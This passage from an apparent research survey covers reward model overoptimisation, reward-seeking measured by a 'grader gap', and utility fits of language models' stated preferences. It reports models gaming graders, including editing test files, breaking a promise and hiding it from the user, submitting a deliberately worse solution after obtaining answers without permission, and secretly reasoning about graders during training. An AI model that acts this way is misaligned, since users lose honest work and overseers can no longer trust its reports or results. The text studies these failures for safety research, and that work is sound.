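| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at about 148 answers. By 24 million, the answer with the highest proxy score is no better on average than one picked at random.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but the formulas were fitted to data rather than derived from theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

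Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the example above, reducing β to 0.2 would move the peak to about 1,400 answers and raise the gain there to 1.25. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than one with 1.2 billion and improved less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers compared only these two sizes and thought both models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

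Both improving and damaging the gold score took a much larger KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n selection. A KL divergence that is safe under one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe under the other.

The same curve appears when developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The drift therefore doesn't depend on a separate reward model.

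### Why the gold score falls

The theorems on light tails showed that normally distributed errors independent of quality would slow the gains without reversing them, so something else must cause the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to unfamiliar answers. As optimisation proceeds, the policy's answers resemble those the proxy learned from less and less, and a rule such as "longer is better" stops being true.

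In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a remedy based on this explanation. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network makes large errors on answers unlike those it has seen, so the researchers subtracted its error from the reward model's score before choosing the best of n answers.

The true score was whether an answer was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-n selection peaked at 79.3% accuracy but fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. With the penalty, it scored 81.1% at 512. On a set of harder reasoning problems, ordinary selection fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The penalty raised the final figure to 11.0%, even though the small network had seen only GSM8K answers. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer scored 22.1%, so selecting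 by the reward model lowered accuracy on these problems.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model that compresses each answer into a short internal summary, keeping only what predicts preference. In policies trained by reinforcement learning, answers that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking had summaries far from those of the starting model's answers. This pattern held across four language models and fifteen datasets. The researchers did not see it in a standard reward model, so developers may not find such outliers in the reward models they already have.

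The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score a policy could reach but not the gold score, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings. Miao and colleagues compared policies trained with and without the penalty against the same opponent, using GPT-4 as the judge. For one model, Llama 2, the penalty cut the share of harmlessness comparisons lost from 63.6% to 34.9% but raised the share of helpfulness comparisons lost from 58.5% to 64.4%. This is consistent with the penalty limiting both useful and harmful changes.

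### How much optimisation the comparisons support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad and colleagues derive one. In their model, an answer's true score is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the starting policy chooses without knowing the scores. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, no policy can improve the average true score by more than

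σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, whichever is smaller.

The proof bounds the gain from below and above. The best of N answers lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, and always choosing it produces a KL divergence of roughly ln N. A KL divergence of K therefore allows a gain of about σ√(2K), and an inequality from information theory shows that no policy can gain more with the same divergence.

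The other bound comes from counting the compared answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one of them yields only an average score. At most about 2pM of the compared answers will suit a given prompt, and picking the best of these gains no more than about σ√(2 ln(2pM)), even if their exact scores are known.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this ceiling. Developers could take about √(2M) answers and use the M comparisons to compare every pair, which ranks the whole set. The policy would then draw a random group of relevant answers, as large as the KL budget allows, and pick the highest-ranked. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so for large budgets the gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. Random errors in the comparisons don't change the form of the law, because each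 answer is compared many times and the errors average out.

More data therefore raises the maximum gain only a little. If every answer suited every prompt (p = 1), 600 comparisons would cap the gain at 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 would cap it at 5.2, so 500 times as much data would raise the cap by 37%.

The researchers tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any amount of selection.

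For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The result held for the larger proxies and for an idealised version of reinforcement learning. Adding noise that reversed about a third of the labels reduced the fit to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

The experiment clearly shows that gains grow very slowly with data, but it shows less clearly that they follow the square root of ln M. A line in ln M itself explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy, and when the labels were noisy it explained slightly more than the square root did. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels were exact, the square root fit the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin. The researchers increased the data by adding prompts,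 from 2 to 1,000, so more comparisons about the same few prompts might help less.

The law suggests a stopping rule in which the KL budget grows in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. In best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is roughly ln n − 1, so twice as many comparisons would justify choosing from about twice as many answers. But p is hard to measure, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for setting the first one. The reported fits also concern the height of each peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs.

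Under the formula, gold scores level off, but measured gold scores can fall. The formula is derived for a proxy that is the best possible estimate of each answer's true score given the data, so a policy that raises the proxy score never lowers the expected true score. When the proxy is a trained network, raising its score can lower the expected true score, especially on answers unlike those in its training data.

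### Length and legal style

Length is the best-documented feature that policies exploit. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that overoptimisation remained, and may have become worse, when the training objective included a correction for length. Policies also learn to repeat themselves, to imitate a good answer's style without its content, and to be excessively cautious.

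In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7.2%. The average response grew from 107 words to 193, and the number of citations rose about tenfold. One case name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times in a set of 84 responses.

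Nearly all the lost accuracy came from missing answers. The share of responses that gave a yes or no in the required form fell from 90% before training to 10.9% afterwards. Many responses probably ran out of room before they reached an answer. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and the reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but Sahoo and Shenk cut off every response at 256 tokens (pieces of words). Their training records show that responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. This explanation is simpler than theirs, which is that the policy learned not to commit itself. They argue that an evasive essay is the best response to a reward that doesn't depend on the answer.

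Either way, the policy did what earned it reward. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that a test with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations. Roughly 35 responses gave an answer, and 66% of those were correct, but the sample is too small to show that the model could still reason as well as before. The experiment was also a single training run with a deliberately crude reward, so it provides little evidence about how often a reward model trained on real judgements would fail this badly.

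A monitor that measures the same features as the reward will fail along with it. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect responses that looked more lawyerly than they were, but it rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1 and stopped distinguishing between responses. The score depended mostly on length, which the reward was already pushing to its limit.

### Penalties written during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for 200 steps on each of two tasks that no program can check, using reward models trained on human preferences. One task was replying to a patient as a counsellor, with a reward model trained on psychologists' judgements, and the other was writing short stories. During training, they tested the model on separate benchmarks scored by other language models.

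When the reward model was the only training signal, its score kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. By the end of training, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The counselling policy also asked several questions in one reply and told patients they had reached insights they had not yet agreed to. The only evidence of flattery comes from sample replies, such as one that included "I love how you framed it" after a patient's remark about ice cream.

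Starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but the reward model scored each reply separately and so could not detect repetition. A slight preference for the word could therefore push it into most replies. The researchers then let the policy hold conversations of up to four replies and gave the reward model the earlier ones as context, but the benchmark score still rose and fell.

The habits also spread to text that the reward model never scored. The story-writing policy writes out its reasoning before each story, and the share of this reasoning that named the internet forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. The reasoning is part of the policy's input when it writes the story, so training can strengthen patterns in both at once.

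Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, changes the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and each match subtracts 0.5 points from the reward. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

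| Task and method | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score near the end | Reward model score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The counselling benchmark runs from 1 to 6 and the story benchmark from 0 to 100. In both tasks, the policy with the lower reward model score produced the better responses. Dynalize slowed the decline in benchmark scores, but its scores also ended slightly below their peaks.

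The penalties quickly reduced some habits. The use of "okay" spread as fast as before until a penalty covered it, then declined. Several rarer habits disappeared within a few steps. But the most common ones persisted at a low level, and in the story task the system had to restore a penalty for excessive length that it had earlier dropped. The reward model still favoured length, so the policy could learn the habit again once the penalty was gone.

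Another approach is to repair the reward model. Under their reinforcement learning law, Gao and colleagues calculated that training a new reward model on fresh judgements at k evenly spaced stages would add β · d · ln k to the gold score, if the coefficients stayed constant. Baldo and colleagues made about 15,000 new comparisons between good replies and replies with the bad habits, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model once. A policy trained on the new model still overoptimised, mostly through different habits. The old and new models had predicted human preferences on test comparisons almost equally well, at 78.5% and 78.6%. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons therefore does little to predict which habits a policy will exploit.

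### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

Yu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in true scores when they checked answers to mathematics problems without a gold model, so the effect is not an artefact of using a model as the judge. A gold model lets researchers measure the effect on tasks that have no answer key, but the value of that measurement depends on how closely the model's judgements match people's.

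The gold model and the proxy may share errors, since both are language models trained on similar text. If both score confident answers too highly, the gold score will keep rising as the policy becomes more confident, and the measured peak will come later than the peak in real quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which was probably worse in their experiment because all their models belonged to the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different families, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

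The labels are also cleaner than human ones. In the original design, the gold model always labels the answer it scores higher as better, whereas people are inconsistent and disagree with one another. Reversing a third of the labels at random reproduces the inconsistency but not a shared bias, which more data would not average out. Baldo and colleagues had three language models judge the same counselling conversations, and all three put Dynalize ahead, by 0.45 to 0.64 points. Their agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of one judge explains the result, but all three could share a bias. Human experts would not supply a clean standard either. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' replies, even with a shared scoring guide.

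A gold model also cannot reveal mistakes in the human judgements it learned from. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which human feedback trained a robotic hand to appear to grasp a ball without actually doing so. A gold model trained on those judgements would have scored the fake grasp as a success and shown no drift.

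## Experiments on language models trained by reinforcement learning

The counselling policy that came to begin most of its replies with "Okay" could have picked up the habit in training without knowing that a reward model favoured the word. But a language model has usually read about reinforcement learning before its own begins, and it may recognise that a program will score its code. It could then learn to work out what the program rewards and do that, whatever its developers intended. This is called reward-seeking, and it may be impossible to tell from a training record whether a model is doing this or wants to write good code.

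### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed accordingly. The logic is close to that of outcome devaluation.

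The simplest way to test whether a model seeks reward would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models are suspicious of such statements. In one trial, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and submitted code in the user's style. Another model appeared loyal to the user but was still seeking reward, because it sided with the user after reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

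The researchers therefore trained the models further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers, all written as if a claim about the grader were true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on it, since the model might imitate an example. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier trained models on documents that do describe a model's behaviour. Some were about a fictional Claude that never hacks its reward, and others were about one driven to maximise it. This training changed how much the models hacked their reward, and the change often persisted through later training.

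Implanting a single belief and seeing a model act on it would be weak evidence that the model seeks reward. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers Python list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists, over explicit for-loops, and then writes more comprehensions. A reward-seeker would do this, but so would a model that tries to please users and infers that users like what the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

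Their solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, while another copy learns the reverse. The difference between the copies is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops − rate when users want them and the grader wants loops

A reward-seeker might write comprehensions 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, a gap of 80 points. A model that served users would have a gap of −80. If the documents only primed the model to write comprehensions, both copies would write more of them and the gap would stay near zero.

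The experiments compared four authorities: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that served as a control. Besides loops versus comprehensions, the researchers tested single versus double quotation marks, and catching errors versus letting a program fail. None of these choices has a right answer. The researchers described each authority's preference in about 4,600 documents and matched the amount of text on the two sides of every conflict.

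To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. One was trained to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please, and the version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and training had moved it towards users without reversing the preference. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for establishing whom a given model favours. Any bias in the documents would also matter less in a comparison, because it could make one authority more persuasive but should affect both versions alike.

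### The gap over a training run

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

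The grader's advantage over users, the leadership and EU law grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. For each of the three comparisons with the grader, the researchers estimated a probability of 1.000 that the average gap had increased. That estimate accounts for chance variation in the sampled answers, but not for how the result might differ if OpenAI repeated the training run.

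The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that required the model to make a promise, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on longer programming exercises and on coding problems that involved a moral dilemma.

Better recall could widen the gap without any change in motive. Suppose a model remembers the documents in a quarter of its answers and always sides with the grader when it does, which produces a gap of 25 points. If a later checkpoint remembers them in half its answers, the gap doubles to 50 points, although the model is no more loyal to the grader. The flat gaps between the other authorities don't rule this out, because better recall wouldn't create a gap in a model that is indifferent between users and the leadership. Højmark and colleagues separately examined this explanation and the possibility that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to remember the documents,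 and concluded that neither accounts for the rise.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

Loops and quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task at all costs and a leadership that demanded honesty, and others described the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish the job. About 300 attempts in each condition gave these rates of broken promises:

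| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

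The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at a rate close to 87% before training on the documents, so it did not learn the behavior from them. The belief that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the promise-breaking. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because so much text about promises made honesty more salient.

In one attempt, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and that the tests would fail if it admitted it couldn't finish. It made the promise and broke it without telling the user.

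A safety tester who saw only the copy with the 9% rate would have found that the model nearly always kept its word. That result would not have predicted how the model behaved when it believed something else about the grader. Training against dishonesty could have the same weakness, since a reward-seeker might learn only that graders reward honesty in situations like those in training. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

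### Narrow rules and general reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model might learn to mark every difficult test to be skipped, and do so without considering what a grader rewards, much as an overtrained rat presses a lever without considering the food. Conversely, a reward-seeker with an accurate grader may never hack, because honest work earns the most reward.

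The grader gap can help distinguish a rule about skipping tests from a general tendency to work out what the grader prefers. Only the general tendency gives a model a reason to change its quotation marks when the grader's preference for them changes.

Redwood Research had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks checked only by unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the unmodified versions on short Python tasks, looking at whether they chose loops or comprehensions. Averaged over the grader's three opponents, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Against users alone, it rose from 29 to 83 points and from 0 to 7, respectively.

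The difference between the models matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and wrote about it more openly. The pattern held on most of the other tasks. The main exception was the promise task for Kimi K2.5, where the gaps were small or negative and very uncertain. All the documents named OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have had little relevance to Kimi K2.5.

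The documents never mention editing tests, so a narrow rule about test files cannot explain these results. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general, but it is less clear that the cheating was responsible. The o3 run suggests that ordinary training on graded tasks can also widen the gap, so a fair comparison would need a model trained for just as long on tests it could not edit.

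*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model rewarded for taking shortcuts may come to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this way of thinking can transfer to new tasks. The survey classifies hacks by what they exploit, in order of sophistication, from surface features such as length to the files and tools developers use to check a model's work. A hack's class does not reveal the model's motive. Editing a test file belongs to the most advanced class, but a model could do it out of habit.

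### What the grader gap leaves open

The rise over training was observed in one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. OpenAI had not yet given these checkpoints safety training, which might have reduced the gap or only changed what the model expected graders to reward. The 33-point gap in gpt-oss-120b shows that a released model can also favour the grader, although the size of any single gap depends partly on how persuasive the documents are.

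The method also requires altering the model being measured. The researchers trained each copy on about 20 million tokens of fiction and did not broadly check whether this changed its behaviour on unrelated tasks. The copies often failed to recall the documents in more complex tasks, even when they could answer direct questions about them. A small gap can therefore mean either that the model does not seek reward or that it did not recall the documents. Future models may recognise implanted beliefs and hide how they would otherwise act.

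The experiment compares only the authorities that the researchers chose. A model that favours the grader over users might give even more weight to something else, such as the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.

The gap also does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from a schemer, which seeks approval to protect its other aims. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking because both change their code when the grader's preference changes. Researchers might tell them apart by implanting a second belief, that the score will not affect the model's training or future use. A model that wanted the score itself would still follow the grader, but a schemer would have no reason to.

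### Reinforcing reasons along with answers

The agent in the earlier example learned to hack because the faulty median test rewarded the wrong answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could learn to hack even if training reinforced only right answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several tests each, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write a special case for the faulty test.

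The researchers first instructed the model to pass the tests at any cost and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this instruction, it hacked 28% of the time. They then selected honest solutions from ten attempts at each problem, used another language model to filter out remaining hacks, and removed two or three more by hand, which left 146 examples. Finally, they trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the instruction deleted, as if the model had reasoned that way unprompted.

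On new problems of the same type, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. Training on the same solutions with the instruction left in place made it hack less.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each solution. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, which asked for the smallest of three numbers, the model noticed that a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considered adding a special case to pass that test, but then wrote the correct function. Training on this example reinforced the thought of cheating along with the honest answer.

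The second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose a model thinks about the tests in 10% of its answers and hacks in half of those, so its hack rate is 5%. After training, it thinks about the tests in 50% of its answers but hacks in only a fifth of those. Its hack rate doubles to 10%, even though it now hacks less often when it thinks about the tests. If it had thought about the tests in 90% of its answers before training, and still hacked in half of those, its hack rate would have fallen from 45% to 10%.

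The results with other models fit this pattern. Training on the examples from GPT-4o-mini increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. All three hacked more after this training than after training with the instruction left in. This transfer is also evidence against a purely hidden signal in the text as the explanation, since models usually pick up such signals only from a model of the same origin.

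Turner, who had suggested the experiment, took it as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to an action. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* pointed out that the training text included the reasoning, so it is not surprising that the model learned to reason that way. Turner's claim also covers computations that never appear in the output. Training makes a text more probable through whatever internal change does so most easily, and that change need not strengthen the computations that first produced the text. Azarbal agreed that training on the answers alone would be a valuable comparison.

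The experiment also trained the model to imitate selected examples instead of using reinforcement learning. If accepted answers earn 1 and others 0, the policy-gradient update from the first section likewise raises the probability of the whole accepted text, including its reasoning. But under that update, thoughts about tests become more common only if answers that contain them earn more on average than answers that don't. Deleting the instruction removed that condition, because the examples then contained the thoughts whether or not they helped. The researchers say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Their result shows that grading every answer correctly does not guarantee that training reinforces good reasons.

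The finding may also be useful to developers. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025) applies the technique to reward hacking. The technique's proponents think it may work even when developers can describe the problem only vaguely, for example as overfitting to the evaluation criteria, and so would struggle to correct the reward itself.

### Thoughts about graders in Claude's training

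Developers can also look for thoughts about graders in what a model writes before it acts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early versions that speculated about a grader even though the task didn't mention one. In one case, the model had to enter a promotional post in a scheduling program. It listed what a grader would probably check, such as whether the post contained a discount code and no hashtags. In another, a user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be wrong and considered how to satisfy the grader, rather than asking the user.

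Anthropic saw no clear examples in the finished model, which also misled users about its work less than earlier models had. The company still called the trend concerning because early versions of the finished model seemed to prioritize appearing to succeed over actually succeeding.

A model's written reasoning can leave out much of what influences its actions. Højmark and colleagues report that, on tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Anthropic therefore examined the internal activity of Opus 4.8 during training. It took readings at fifty random points in each of tens of thousands of episodes and used a trained network to turn each reading into a short description. A classifier built on Claude then judged whether each description concerned a grader.

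In about 5% of episodes, the method found thoughts about a grader when neither the task nor the model's output had mentioned one. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts mentioned grading, the model appeared to adapt its behaviour to exploit the grader.

These figures are rough. With fifty readings per episode, a false-alarm rate of one reading in a thousand would flag about 5% of episodes even if the model never thought about graders. Anthropic had some evidence from other experiments that the readings were not simply made up, and it noted that sampling so few points could also make 5% an underestimate. But it did not trust the method to give precise rates. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the card's evaluators come largely from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

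Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 followed twelve days later. According to Højmark and colleagues, it reports that Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from others. This difference and the unspoken reasoning about graders both increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell.

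This intervention is stronger evidence than a count of thoughts, because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. The fall in reward is harder to interpret on its own, because suppressing a representation can damage a model's output in general, as Anthropic found when it suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the Fable 5 card, reports hidden grader awareness in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of hacking, with 6% actively exploitative. The Opus 4.8 figures cover all kinds of training, so comparing the two does not show that Fable 5 was more aware.

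A model can also reason about a grader without trying to get the highest score from it. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model gained access to the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious.

### How the theories compare with the results

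Cotra and Kokotajlo argued that training pushes a model towards seeking reward whenever its other aims reduce its reward. The o3 run's results go in the direction they predicted, but the run didn't test their proposed cause, because the researchers did not vary how often o3's graders rewarded the wrong behaviour. The toy model of varied training relies on the assumption that a tendency to think about reward carries over from one environment to another. After training on tests they could edit, the reward-hacking models gave more weight to a grader's preferences about loops, which is some evidence for that assumption.

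The results weigh more heavily against the 2022 version of Turner's argument, in which he saw no particular reason for thoughts about reward to take hold, and are compatible with his later concession about language models. They do not show that these models are reward optimizers in his narrower sense, because neither experiment made a model choose between the task and the reward. A model gives up nothing by changing its quotation marks to suit a grader, and in the promise test the model gave up its honesty but still finished the task.

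Gao's point that "reward" has no single meaning also applies, because the documents would influence a model whichever part of the grading process it cared about. The behavioural selection model similarly predicts that reward-seekers and schemers will act alike while the grader matters.

Shard theory predicts that a model's motives depend on context, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected the same of advanced systems. The o3 gap was larger on short Python tasks than on longer exercises. But the copies were also worse at bringing up the documents in complex settings, and poor recall would produce the same pattern as a change of motive. The difference is evidence for context-dependent motives only if it remains when the model recalls the grader's preference equally well in both kinds of task.

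## Measurements of the preferences language models express

In the experiments with graders, researchers inferred what a model favours from how it wrote code. Researchers can also ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and check whether the answers fit a single ranking. Large models do well on this test of coherence, but it is less clear whether their answers stay the same when the question is asked differently, or whether learning from reward did much to shape them.

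### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models short descriptions of two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked them to reply with only the letter of the one they preferred. The outcomes included the model receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Because answers vary, the researchers repeated each question, ten times in most experiments, and presented the options in both orders. The share of answers favouring an outcome estimates how likely the model is to choose it.

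They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce these shares. They used a method that goes back to the psychologist Thurstone in 1927, in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has an average utility of 0, the model should choose x 76% of the time when both standard deviations are 1, and 92% of the time when both are 0.5. A computer adjusts μ and σ for every outcome until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

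The fit is then tested on choices that were not used to produce it. It would predict these poorly for a policy with circular preferences, like the one trained on rock, paper, scissors. High accuracy is therefore evidence of coherence, as it was for the agents that looked for coloured objects in mazes.

### How well one ranking predicts choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models on a set of 500 outcomes. A single utility function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also more decisive, and their choices formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were random.

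Measurements on newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four domains, including policies and the lives of people from different countries. The fits predicted 94.4% of new choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) reached 92.8% for GPT-5.1 on 144 teaching scenarios.

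A 50% baseline is sometimes too low for these figures. Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each of 48 teaching principles, one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that violated it. A model might rank every scenario that followed a principle above every neutral one, and every neutral one above every violation, but choose at random within each group. That rule would determine 67% of the pairs, and guessing the rest would bring the accuracy to about 84%. Much of GPT-5.1's coherence on this test could therefore come from distinguishing good teaching from bad.

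Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities behave as decision theory requires. A model that maximises expected utility should value a 50% chance of $100 halfway between $100 and nothing, and larger models came closer to doing so. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility outcome more than 60% of the time.

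Choices that fit one ranking today may not fit it later. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay, its choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which divides the value of a payment by 1 + kt after a delay of t months. If k were 0.1, for example, $1,500 in a year would be worth $682 now, so the $1,000 would be the better choice. If both payments were five years further away, the $1,500 would be worth $183 and the $1,000 only $143. An agent that followed this curve would therefore plan to wait for the larger payment but switch to the smaller one when it came due.

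The most widely discussed results concern what models prefer. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, a · ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o treated about ten lives in the United States as equal to one in Japan. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

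An exchange rate of ten may reflect only a weak preference. If the two countries share the same a, a rate of ten requires a gap of 2.3a between their values of b. Suppose every utility has a standard deviation of 1. With a = 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 95% of the time, but with a = 0.1 it would do so only 56% of the time. When a model gives little weight to the number of lives, a slight preference between countries is enough to produce a large exchange rate.

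### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the rankings depended on the form of the question. They translated it into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased it, relabelled the options and placed it after long extracts from software projects. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes, which is good evidence that the answers are not arbitrary. However, because the 500 outcomes range from very good to very bad, the correlation can remain high even if many preferences between similarly ranked outcomes change.

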